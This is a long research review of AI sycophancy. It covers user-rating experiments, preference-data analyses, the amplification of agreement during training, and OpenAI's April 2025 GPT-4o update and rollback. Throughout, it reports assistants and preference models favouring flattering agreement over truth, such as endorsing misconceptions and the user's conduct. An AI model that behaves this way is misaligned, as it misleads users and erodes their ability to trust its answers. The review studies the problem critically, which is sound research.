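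Researchers who have already collected ratings from live chats could show the transcripts to new people and give them the same questionnaire. They would need transcripts from a neutral assistant as well, because readers might rate every chat lower simply because it isn't about them. The relevant quantity is

(S − N, rated by users) − (S − N, rated by readers),

where S and N are again the average ratings of the sycophantic and neutral assistants. A positive result would mean that flattery impresses its recipient more than it impresses an onlooker.

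Readers who know the praise is insincere might mainly lose trust in the assistant's performance. Nass and Yen report that people thought a computer that criticised others was more intelligent than one that praised others, even though they viewed the critical computer more negatively. A reader might therefore find a flattering assistant pleasant but unintelligent.

Lee's second experiment suggests that busy users should be more forgiving than those with time to think. Evidence from older computers gives this some support, but no comparable experiment with AI assistants does yet. Half of the students in the debugging study by Bo and colleagues noticed no difference between a sycophantic chatbot and a more candid one, which fits the prediction, but all the students were working on a difficult task under time pressure. Comparing them with a second group that only read the chatbots' replies would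 show whether the work distracted them.

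## From ratings to products: preference data and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies that train assistants on people's preferences may make them sycophantic without meaning to. The argument has three steps: people rate agreeable answers higher, developers use these ratings to train models and decide which ones to release, and the models therefore become more agreeable. Most of the experiments described so far address only the first step. Evidence on the other two comes from training data and from the history of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025.

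Ratings usually enter training through comparisons. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

### What people chose in the training data

In 2023, when today's assistants did not yet exist, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in data that Anthropic had used for its early assistants. They took 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. They then modelled people's choices as

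P(people prefer A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of the corresponding feature, and σ turns the sum into a probability.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of people's choices, though an authoritative tone predicted them better in some versions of the analysis. The effect was small, as no feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points, for instance from 50% to 56%. People also favoured truthful answers.

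Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people would choose a convincing falsehood over the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the colour red angers bulls. For each, a model wrote one persuasive paragraph supporting the misconception and another explaining the mistake, and five crowdworkers chose between them without looking anything up. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, rated more likely to be true.

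The study's most striking percentages describe how Claude 2's preference model scored responses, not what people chose. The model scored the sycophantic paragraph above a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic paragraph above a full explanation 45% of the time.

The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the answers neither flattered nor corrected them. Someone who believed that red angers bulls might well have chosen the sycophantic paragraph more often.

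In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta's AI laboratory, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) returned to the question with three datasets, including the one from Anthropic. They used an AI grader to score how agreeable each answer was and to judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and leaves out ties.

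| Dataset and who made the choices | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Chose the more agreeable answer when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers playing the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

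Some of this preference is reasonable, because users are often right. When a user made a valid factual claim, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 14 to 15 percentage points in the first two datasets and by 4 in the third. Invalid claims about morals or relationships are a better test of sycophancy, but the results for them conflict. The margin was 3 points in HH-RLHF, 23 in Chatbot Arena and −2 in Community Alignment.

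Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter from people's preferences. The averages support this conclusion, but Chatbot Arena voters heavily favoured agreement when they were wrong about how to treat others. These voters are the raters most like ordinary users because they judge answers to their own questions. This group may be small, since the minimum was just over 100 comparisons, but even at that size the margin of error would be at most 19 points.

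### How a weak preference can grow

Even a weak preference can have a large effect if a developer trains hard on it. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one is more agreeable, and people choose that one 59% of the time. A standard preference model would set the difference between their scores to

ln(0.59 / 0.41) ≈ 0.36.

In training, the assistant earns these scores but pays a penalty for moving away from how it originally answered. If β is the strength of the penalty and training works perfectly, then

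odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(0.36/β).

An assistant that began by agreeing half the time would agree 59% of the time with β = 1, which matches people's preference, and 86% of the time with β = 0.2. In practice, answers also differ in other ways, and the rewards for truthfulness may outweigh the reward for agreement.

Measurements from real training are mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that, during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to slant its feedback towards a user's taste and to repeat a user's mistakes. But when they used the preference model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, repeated mistakes became less common. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

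In a harder test, the researchers told a model to argue for misconceptions, generated 4,096 answers for each one, and had the preference model choose among them. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always picked a truthful answer when one was available would have lowered that to about 25%, so for about half of these misconceptions, the preference model chose a sycophantic answer over a truthful one.

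Assistants can also become more agreeable without any human ratings. Developers increasingly use AI models as judges in training, with written criteria for a good answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and compared it with one whose criteria played these values down. The first model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and values picked at random sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models. An assistant's agreeableness therefore does not prove that its developer trained it on ratings that favoured flattery.

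### The April 2025 update

The GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of a company using user approval both to train a model and to decide whether to release it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

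Before release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions of a product. These users seemed to like it, and the company's automated tests also looked good, though none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April.

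Users complained at once. Someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

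OpenAI gave two explanations within a few days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, longer explanation attributed them to the combined changes and said the thumbs signal had probably amplified the problem. Neither mentions a version trained without that signal, which would have shown how much it contributed. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams at OpenAI concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked, which is closer to the first explanation.

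The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Users liked the update in a test that recorded average reactions, while the public complaints came from what the newspaper calls OpenAI's most vocal users. A version that slightly pleases most people and infuriates a few can produce both results. OpenAI's accounts do not report that average ratings or use fell after the release. The model's praise may also have become more irritating with repetition, as the first account's remarks about short-term feedback suggest.

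The restored version was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to the newspaper, these included the March version that the company had just gone back to. Users had forced OpenAI to undo the latest increase in flattery, but many kept using the restored version.

### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025 users protested again, this time over losing the more sycophantic model. OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default on 7 August and removed GPT-4o for most users. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reports OpenAI's own measurements, in which sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5 in targeted tests. In early real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

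Under the hashtag #Keep4o, people on the social network X demanded GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it as an option within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, which set off an even larger wave of posts. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that protesters called the later models "cold", "robotic" and "soulless".

Users' posts don't establish that they missed the flattery. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described dependence on it for work. Others objected to losing the choice, including one user who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

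Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used an AI model to sort the reasons people gave, with up to two reasons per post.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
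| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social values | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

None of these categories is about agreement. Someone who writes that GPT-4o understood her could mean that it was warm, followed complicated requests, or told her she was right. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in all three respects. To find out which one she missed, OpenAI would have had to offer her a model with GPT-4o's warmth and GPT-5's readiness to disagree.

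The protesters were also few. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, when ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users. But the number of people who posted is a poor guide to how many others felt the same. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI estimated, from a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be about 1.2 million people, nearly 200 times the number of accounts in Wu's collection.

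### Why forum posts can't settle how common a reaction is

The same problem affects the Reddit analysis in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, where positive feelings towards sycophancy appeared in about 10% of discussions and complaints of damaged trust in only 1.3%. About 8% of discussions covered how to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, so flattery may put off more people than the trust figure suggests.

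The researchers searched a forum about ChatGPT for 73 words related to sycophancy and found 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They used word lists to count themes and emotions, and they say the results are not true rates. This method can easily misclassify a comment. For example, "I love that it finally stopped flattering me" contains a positive word and a reference to flattery, but its writer is glad the flattery stopped.

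Even perfect counting would leave the question of who posts. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users distrust ChatGPT because it flatters them, and that 2% of these write about it, compared with 0.2% of the other 900. The distrustful users would then write

(100 × 0.02) / (100 × 0.02 + 900 × 0.002) ≈ 53%

of the posts. If most of them had instead given up on ChatGPT and its forum, so that only 0.1% posted, their share would be about 5%. The true figure is 10% in both cases. People who never notice the flattery can't post about it at all.

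The comments are more useful for showing how differently people respond once they notice the sycophancy. One commenter skips past the compliments to the answer. Another moved to a rival chatbot and was pleased that it had called an offensive joke rude. A third stopped talking to AI about personal matters. A fourth had pursued a project because ChatGPT was so encouraging, then lost all motivation after realising that it encouraged everything. People who notice the sycophancy might leave, stay or change the settings, and a single rating of trust would not distinguish between these responses.

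### Do users actually come back?

In lab studies, people say they would rather return to a sycophantic assistant than to a disapproving one. The closest thing to public evidence that they actually do is the test of the April 2025 update. Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

This evidence shows what people did, rather than what they said they would do, when using the product for their own purposes. But the report gives no figures, and the version differed from the other versions tested in more than sycophancy. Engineers had also tried to improve its science, coding and memory, any of which could bring people back. OpenAI had picked the best performer from a handful of versions, and the top result in such a test is usually partly due to luck.

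Nor does the test necessarily contradict the ceiling on approval in experiments with default assistants. Those experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit from extra flattery, while a company can detect a tiny one. Suppose half of users return on a given day, and a more sycophantic version raises this to 50.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a company would need about

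2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.005² ≈ 157,000

users for each version. No academic experiment on sycophancy described here came close to that, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI could therefore settle the question by changing only how readily the model agrees and recording who returned over several months. No public data of this kind link sycophancy to return, so the effect on a deployed product remains unproven.

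If such a link did appear, it wouldn't show that users were satisfied, because the company's figures would also count users who depend on ChatGPT as loyal customers. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) found concerns about addiction in about 1.4% of the same Reddit discussions, with some users unable to make decisions or manage their emotions without ChatGPT.

By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. A spokeswoman said it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is evidence that OpenAI had a commercial incentive to keep users coming back, but it does not show that the company met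 the goal by making the model flatter people.

### How laboratories weigh approval

After the April update, OpenAI made it an explicit rule to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if user tests looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and, in its first account, promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and the three-week experiment with sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants suggests that sycophancy can remain appealing over time.

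By October 2026, according to PCWPlus, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to stay helpful and empathetic while pointing out mistakes and questioning unfounded claims. This aim separates warmth from agreement, but it leaves open how much approval the company would give up when users dislike the correction itself.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta propose dealing with the conflict earlier, in the ratings. They recommend collecting preferences from more representative groups of people, then checking whether the data reward agreement where users are wrong and giving those comparisons less weight. Their paper is research and does not commit Meta to changing its products. Under the proposal, people's preferences would still guide tone and usefulness but count for less in judging whether the user is right. Someone would still have to decide which claims are wrong, which is fairly easy for a historical date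 and much harder for a quarrel between sisters.

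## What explains the conflicting results

Experiments on AI assistants disagree on whether flattery benefits a company. The table compares their results. A plus sign means people rated the sycophantic assistant higher, and "points" are points on the rating scale.

| Experiment | Task | Form of sycophancy | Comparison arm | How obvious | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, written replies | Imagined conflicts | Endorsed the user's conduct | Disapproving | Moderately | Moral trust | +0.61 points in a machine-like style, −0.02 in a warm one |
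| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Own conflicts | Endorsed the user's conduct | Disapproving | Moderately | Trust, return intention | +0.43 to +0.61 points |
| Rathje and colleagues | Politics | Validated the user's views | Challenging | Little | Enjoyment, choice | People preferred and chose it |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy | Agreed and backed down | Default; objective | Unknown | Satisfaction | −0.17 to −0.12 points against the default, +0.47 to +0.52 against the objective one |
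| Hall and Hart | Relationship problems | Validated the user's thinking | Default; challenging | Unknown | Enjoyment | Similar to the default, higher than the challenging one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, single chat | Own situation | Affirmed the user | Neutral | Unknown | Support received | d = +0.73 for esteem, +0.07 for information |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, free choice | Own situation | Affirmed the user | Neutral and challenging | Unknown | Choice | 54.6% chose it out of three |
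| Song and colleagues | Online discussion | Reinforced the user's views | Balanced; opposing | Unknown | Trust | −0.32 points against the balanced one, +0.61 against the opposing one |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Decisions, such as investing | Extra agreement and flattery | Default | Unknown | Usefulness, enjoyment | Lower |
| Bo and colleagues | Debugging | Endorsed misconceptions | Friendly but corrective | Little | Helpfulness, reliability | No clear difference |
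| Sun and Wang | Self-driving cars | Adopted the user's opinion | Balanced | Very with compliments, probably less without | Authenticity | −0.48 points with compliments, +0.38 without |
| Yu and Rau | Reading about conflicts | Rising levels of validation | Critical and neutral | Very, at the top levels | Trust | Rose, then fell |
| Carro | Factual questions | Agreed with every guess and gave praise | Default | Very | Reliance | 58% relied on it throughout, against 94% |

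The column on obviousness is partly guesswork, since few of the researchers asked people what they had noticed.

The results disagree most between Cheng and colleagues' live chats and Carro's factual questions, but the two studies differ in every column, so we can't tell from these two alone which difference matters. It is more useful to compare experiments that have more in common, or groups within one experiment.

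### Subject matter

Perhaps people want support when they ask about their own conduct and correct answers when they ask about facts. A woman who asks whether she was right to scold her brother may be glad to hear yes. If she asks when Napoleon died, an assistant that just repeats her guess is no use to her. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when describing what they wanted from AI.

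If this explanation is right, the same sycophantic behaviour should raise ratings in a personal conversation and lower them on a factual question. The live chats and Carro's experiment fit this prediction, but two other studies don't. In Bo and colleagues' study, students made far less progress on their programs with the agreeable chatbot than with the corrective one, yet rated it about as highly. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people disliked extra sycophancy even though some of their decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger, had no right answer.

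But the debugging study was small, its chatbot agreed less blatantly than Carro's, and students couldn't easily tell whether a poor score was the chatbot's fault. The last difference may matter most. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, which didn't vary sycophancy, students followed an inaccurate assistant less often only if they saw the correct answers. A bad answer therefore seems to reduce trust in an assistant when the user finds out it was bad, which happens more often with factual questions, such as dates, than with advice about family quarrels.

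Subject matter might also affect how easily people notice sycophancy. Rehani and colleagues had people read conversations about either moral questions or personal problems, with a chatbot that was either highly sycophantic or challenging. On a five-point scale of uncritical agreement, readers' ratings of the two chatbots differed by 1.97 points in the moral conversations and 1.53 in the personal ones, and a second sample showed the same pattern. But both subjects lack checkable answers, and none of the experiments in the table compared people's ratings of the same sycophantic assistant on a factual question and a personal one.

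### The comparison arm

If the results conflict because studies chose different comparison assistants, a sycophantic assistant should do well against one that condemns the user, less well against a neutral one, and no better than a default assistant that already flatters. This explanation is easier to test because some researchers used several comparison assistants with the same task and questionnaire.

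In the experiments by Naveed and Fain, Song and colleagues, and Hall and Hart, the sycophantic assistant beat the more critical alternative but not the default or balanced one. Each team could therefore have reported that people prefer sycophancy if it had compared the sycophantic assistant only with the critical one.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* provides further evidence that default assistants are already sycophantic. In its number-rule experiment, 5.9% of people found the rule with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 8.4% with one instructed to confirm their guesses, and 11.8% with one instructed to validate them enthusiastically. The first two rates were equivalent in an exploratory test. These figures measure success at the task rather than approval of the chatbot, but they show that an ordinary chatbot can mislead people about as much as a deliberately sycophantic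 one.

The choice of comparison assistant can't fully explain the conflicting results. Carro's study and Conlon and Schwardmann's study both compared a sycophantic assistant with a default one, so the two versions should have done about equally well. Instead, people relied less on the sycophantic version in Carro's study and found it less useful in Conlon and Schwardmann's.

People don't prefer sycophancy only because they dislike criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants rated the sycophantic assistant much higher for esteem support than a neutral one that criticised nobody. If people were mainly avoiding criticism, the neutral assistant should also have been clearly more popular than the challenging one when participants chose freely among the three, but the gap was only about 1.5 standard errors. This counts only first choices, though, so people who chose the sycophantic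 assistant might still have strongly preferred the neutral one to the challenging one.

### Obviousness and manner

Sun and Wang suggest that friendly cues such as praise and agreement can add up until the assistant seems to be acting strategically. If so, agreement would raise trust when it seems sincere and lower it when it seems designed to please.

Rehani and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Their readers rated each chatbot on uncritical agreement, excitement and obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please). The table gives the correlations between these ratings and two outcomes in two samples of just under 300 people each.

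| Perceived quality | Trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.18 and −0.23 |
| Excitement | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.32 |

Agreement looks irrelevant here, but readers who saw more agreement also tended to see more obsequiousness. A regression on the published correlations can separate the two. Among readers who found a chatbot equally obsequious and excited, an extra standard deviation of agreement went with 0.20 standard deviations more trust in one sample and 0.14 in the other. The corresponding figures for obsequiousness are −0.49 and −0.53. Agreement thus seems to help trust a little when obsequiousness is held constant. These are only correlations, though, and readers who already distrusted a chatbot might have been quicker to call it obsequious. The readers were also judging other people's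 conversations, where flattery may be easier to spot.

The two most comparable experiments from different laboratories each varied sycophancy and manner separately. For manner, Cheng and colleagues compared warm and machine-like written replies, and Sun and Wang compared complimentary and neutral agents. Their outcomes, moral trust and authenticity, overlap because the moral-trust scale includes a rating of whether the adviser is genuine. To put the differences on the same scale, I divide each by the spread of its ratings, estimating the spread for moral trust from a confidence interval.

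| Sycophantic assistant's lead, in standard deviations | Plain manner | Friendly manner | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust (Cheng and colleagues) | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Authenticity (Sun and Wang) | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

In both experiments, a friendly manner made the sycophantic assistant compare less favourably. The two changes are within sampling error of each other, and their average, weighted towards the more precise one, is about −0.4 (95% confidence interval −0.6 to −0.1). This probably overestimates the size of the effect, because both outcomes stand out for their significant interactions.

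The change has two parts, which can be separated in scale points:

moral trust: −0.63 = −0.22 − 0.41
authenticity: −0.86 = −0.54 − 0.32.

The first number on each right-hand side is what the sycophantic assistant lost by being friendly, and the second is what the other assistant gained. Obvious flattery can explain the loss, but the gain needs a different explanation, perhaps that users accept disagreement more easily from a friendly assistant. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the gain accounts for about two-thirds of the change, so suspicion of flattery may have played only a minor part.

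The experiments also used different tasks and comparison conditions, and the warm disapproving replies in Cheng and colleagues' study were milder in substance as well as in tone.

An assistant's manner can still change the result of an experiment that compares only two assistants. By Sun and Wang's averages, a complimentary agent that adapts to the user scores 0.48 points below a complimentary balanced one, but only 0.16 below a neutral balanced one. A neutral agent that adapts scores 0.38 above the neutral balanced one. An experiment that compares a warm, sycophantic assistant with a dry, critical one therefore mixes the effects of sycophancy and manner, as Naveed and Fain acknowledge theirs did.

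Some results count against the explanation that flattery backfires when it is obvious. The warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered trust in a sycophantic assistant only slightly, and Fogg and Nass's players enjoyed praise that they knew was meaningless. But neither group was told that anyone stood to gain from the praise, so these results are weaker evidence about flattery that looks strategic.

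The explanation that obvious flattery lowers trust while subtle flattery doesn't becomes circular if we judge how obvious flattery is by whether trust fell, because no result could then count against it. Summaries of the research don't settle how often users notice sycophancy. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) concludes that they are unlikely to notice it, while *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* emphasises that they can find excessive agreement inauthentic or manipulative. Both could be true of different assistants, so researchers need to measure how obvious the flattery is separately from trust.

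### What people rate

The results might also conflict because researchers ask people different questions. If so, a sycophantic assistant should do well on some outcomes and badly on others within the same experiment.

The sycophantic assistant had a large lead in esteem support but almost none in information, which fits this prediction. Hall and Hart's results fit it too, since people enjoyed the validating chatbot more but felt they had learned more from the challenging one. One of Carro's participants gave a reason to enjoy an assistant rather than to rely on it: "it was nice to make me believe in my answer".

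Advice can also influence people who trust it less. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but it affected their view of the conflict just as much. Similarly, the warnings lowered trust in a sycophantic assistant without detectably reducing its influence. Researchers who measured only trust might conclude that these people had protected themselves against the advice, while those who measured only influence would miss the drop in trust.

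But the choice of outcome doesn't explain why Carro's findings about trust differ from those of the live chats, because broad judgments of an assistant seem to rise and fall together. The live chats gave similar leads on every rating, while Carro found less reliance and, among people who saw the correct answers, less self-reported trust. In Rehani and colleagues' correlations, obsequiousness went with lower scores on both trust and intention to use, and excitement with higher scores on both. The choice of outcome matters more when one question is about comfort and another is about learning.

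### Weak evidence

The best-known evidence that sycophancy lowers trust comes from two papers, one by Carro and the other by Sun and Wang. Exclusions weaken Carro's experiment, and reliance on indirect effects weakens Sun and Wang's. By contrast, Cheng et al. and Ibrahim et al. preregistered their main experiments and recruited many more people.

Carro's result is also suspiciously large. A drop from 94% to 58% converts to a Cohen's d of about 1.3 by the usual method, more than four times the leads in the live chats. A replication with more participants would probably find a smaller drop, even if Carro is right about the direction.

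Some negative findings persist in larger experiments, which suggests they aren't all flukes. Yu and Rau had about a thousand participants and found that trust fell at the highest levels of validation. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was also large. Neither study repeats Carro's experiment, but together they make it likely that people sometimes mind extra flattery.

The positive findings also have weaknesses. Comparing sycophantic assistants with disapproving or challenging ones can make sycophancy look more attractive than it is, and recruiting more people doesn't solve that problem. The research teams also overlap. Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee worked on both the *Science* experiments and the three-week study, and Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello worked on both the political experiments and the Social Sycophancy Scale. The warning-label experiment used an assistant modelled on the one in the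 live chats. Such overlap is normal and makes results easier to compare, but it means there have been fewer independent tests than papers.

### Reviews and experiments that vary two things

No published meta-analysis appears to pool these experiments, and the available reviews have other purposes. Batzner and colleagues reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy in language models and found that none of the studies in their sample explicitly measured how people perceive it. They also warn that differing definitions make studies hard to compare. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers to examine what counts as sycophancy, and Iyer summarises studies one at a time.

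A simple average of the results wouldn't help much, because it would depend on how many researchers chose a disapproving assistant and how many chose a default one. A meta-analysis could try to adjust for such choices, but there are only about a dozen experiments, and the features that might matter tend to occur together. For instance, Carro's experiment is the only one about simple factual questions, and it also has some of the most blatant flattery.

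Experiments that vary two features at once are more informative. Two of these studied manner, and the political experiment by Rathje and colleagues separated validation from one-sided facts. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on biased information and sycophancy, though it tests how they affect attitudes to ranked-choice voting. None of these experiments separates subject matter from obviousness.

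To test whether subject matter or the obviousness of the sycophancy explains the results, researchers could have people ask about either a historical date or a quarrel, and give them a sycophantic or candid assistant with either a plain or a gushing manner. If subject matter explains the results, the sycophantic assistant should do worse than the candid one on the date and better on the quarrel, whatever its manner. If obviousness explains them, it should do worse when it gushes and better when it is plain, whatever the subject. The researchers should show correct answers to only half of the people who ask about dates, because the effect of discovering an error could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the subject.

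Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. With N people divided equally, the standard error of the change in the sycophantic assistant's lead is about 4/√N standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.4, the researchers would need

N ≈ (2.8 × 4 / 0.4)² = 784,

or about 1,400 for a change of 0.3. With 224 people, Sun and Wang could reliably detect only a change of about 0.75.

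### How the explanations rank

The best-supported explanation is that studies compare sycophantic assistants with different alternatives. Several teams found that the same sycophantic assistant beat a critical one but not a default or balanced one, with the task and questions held constant within each experiment. The next best-supported explanation is that studies measure different outcomes. Randomised experiments show that people can get more comfort from a sycophantic assistant without getting more information, and can enjoy it more while feeling that they learn less. Differences in outcome explain many of the mixed results, but few of the disagreements about trust itself.

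The obviousness of the flattery ranks third among the explanations. It explains well why an extra-flattering assistant sometimes does worse than an ordinary one, and the two experiments on manner are consistent with it. But nobody has varied how strategic the flattery looks while keeping everything else constant. Subject matter has the least support as a separate cause, mainly because nobody has tested it properly. It may matter because people can check facts, or because constant agreement stands out when someone has asked for a correct answer.

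Weak evidence is hard to place in this ranking because it gives us reason to doubt some results but doesn't explain how people respond. It is compatible with the explanations based on the comparison arm and the outcome, since both would matter even if every experiment were flawless. But it competes with obviousness and subject matter, which have less to explain if we trust the negative findings less.

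Several of these explanations probably contribute to the disagreement between Carro and the live chats. If Cheng and colleagues had compared their sycophantic assistant with a default one, it would probably have had little or no lead, because it endorsed users about as often as ordinary models did. That would explain the difference between a gain and a tie. Carro found a loss, and the most likely reasons are that the agreement was blatant and did not help answer the questions.
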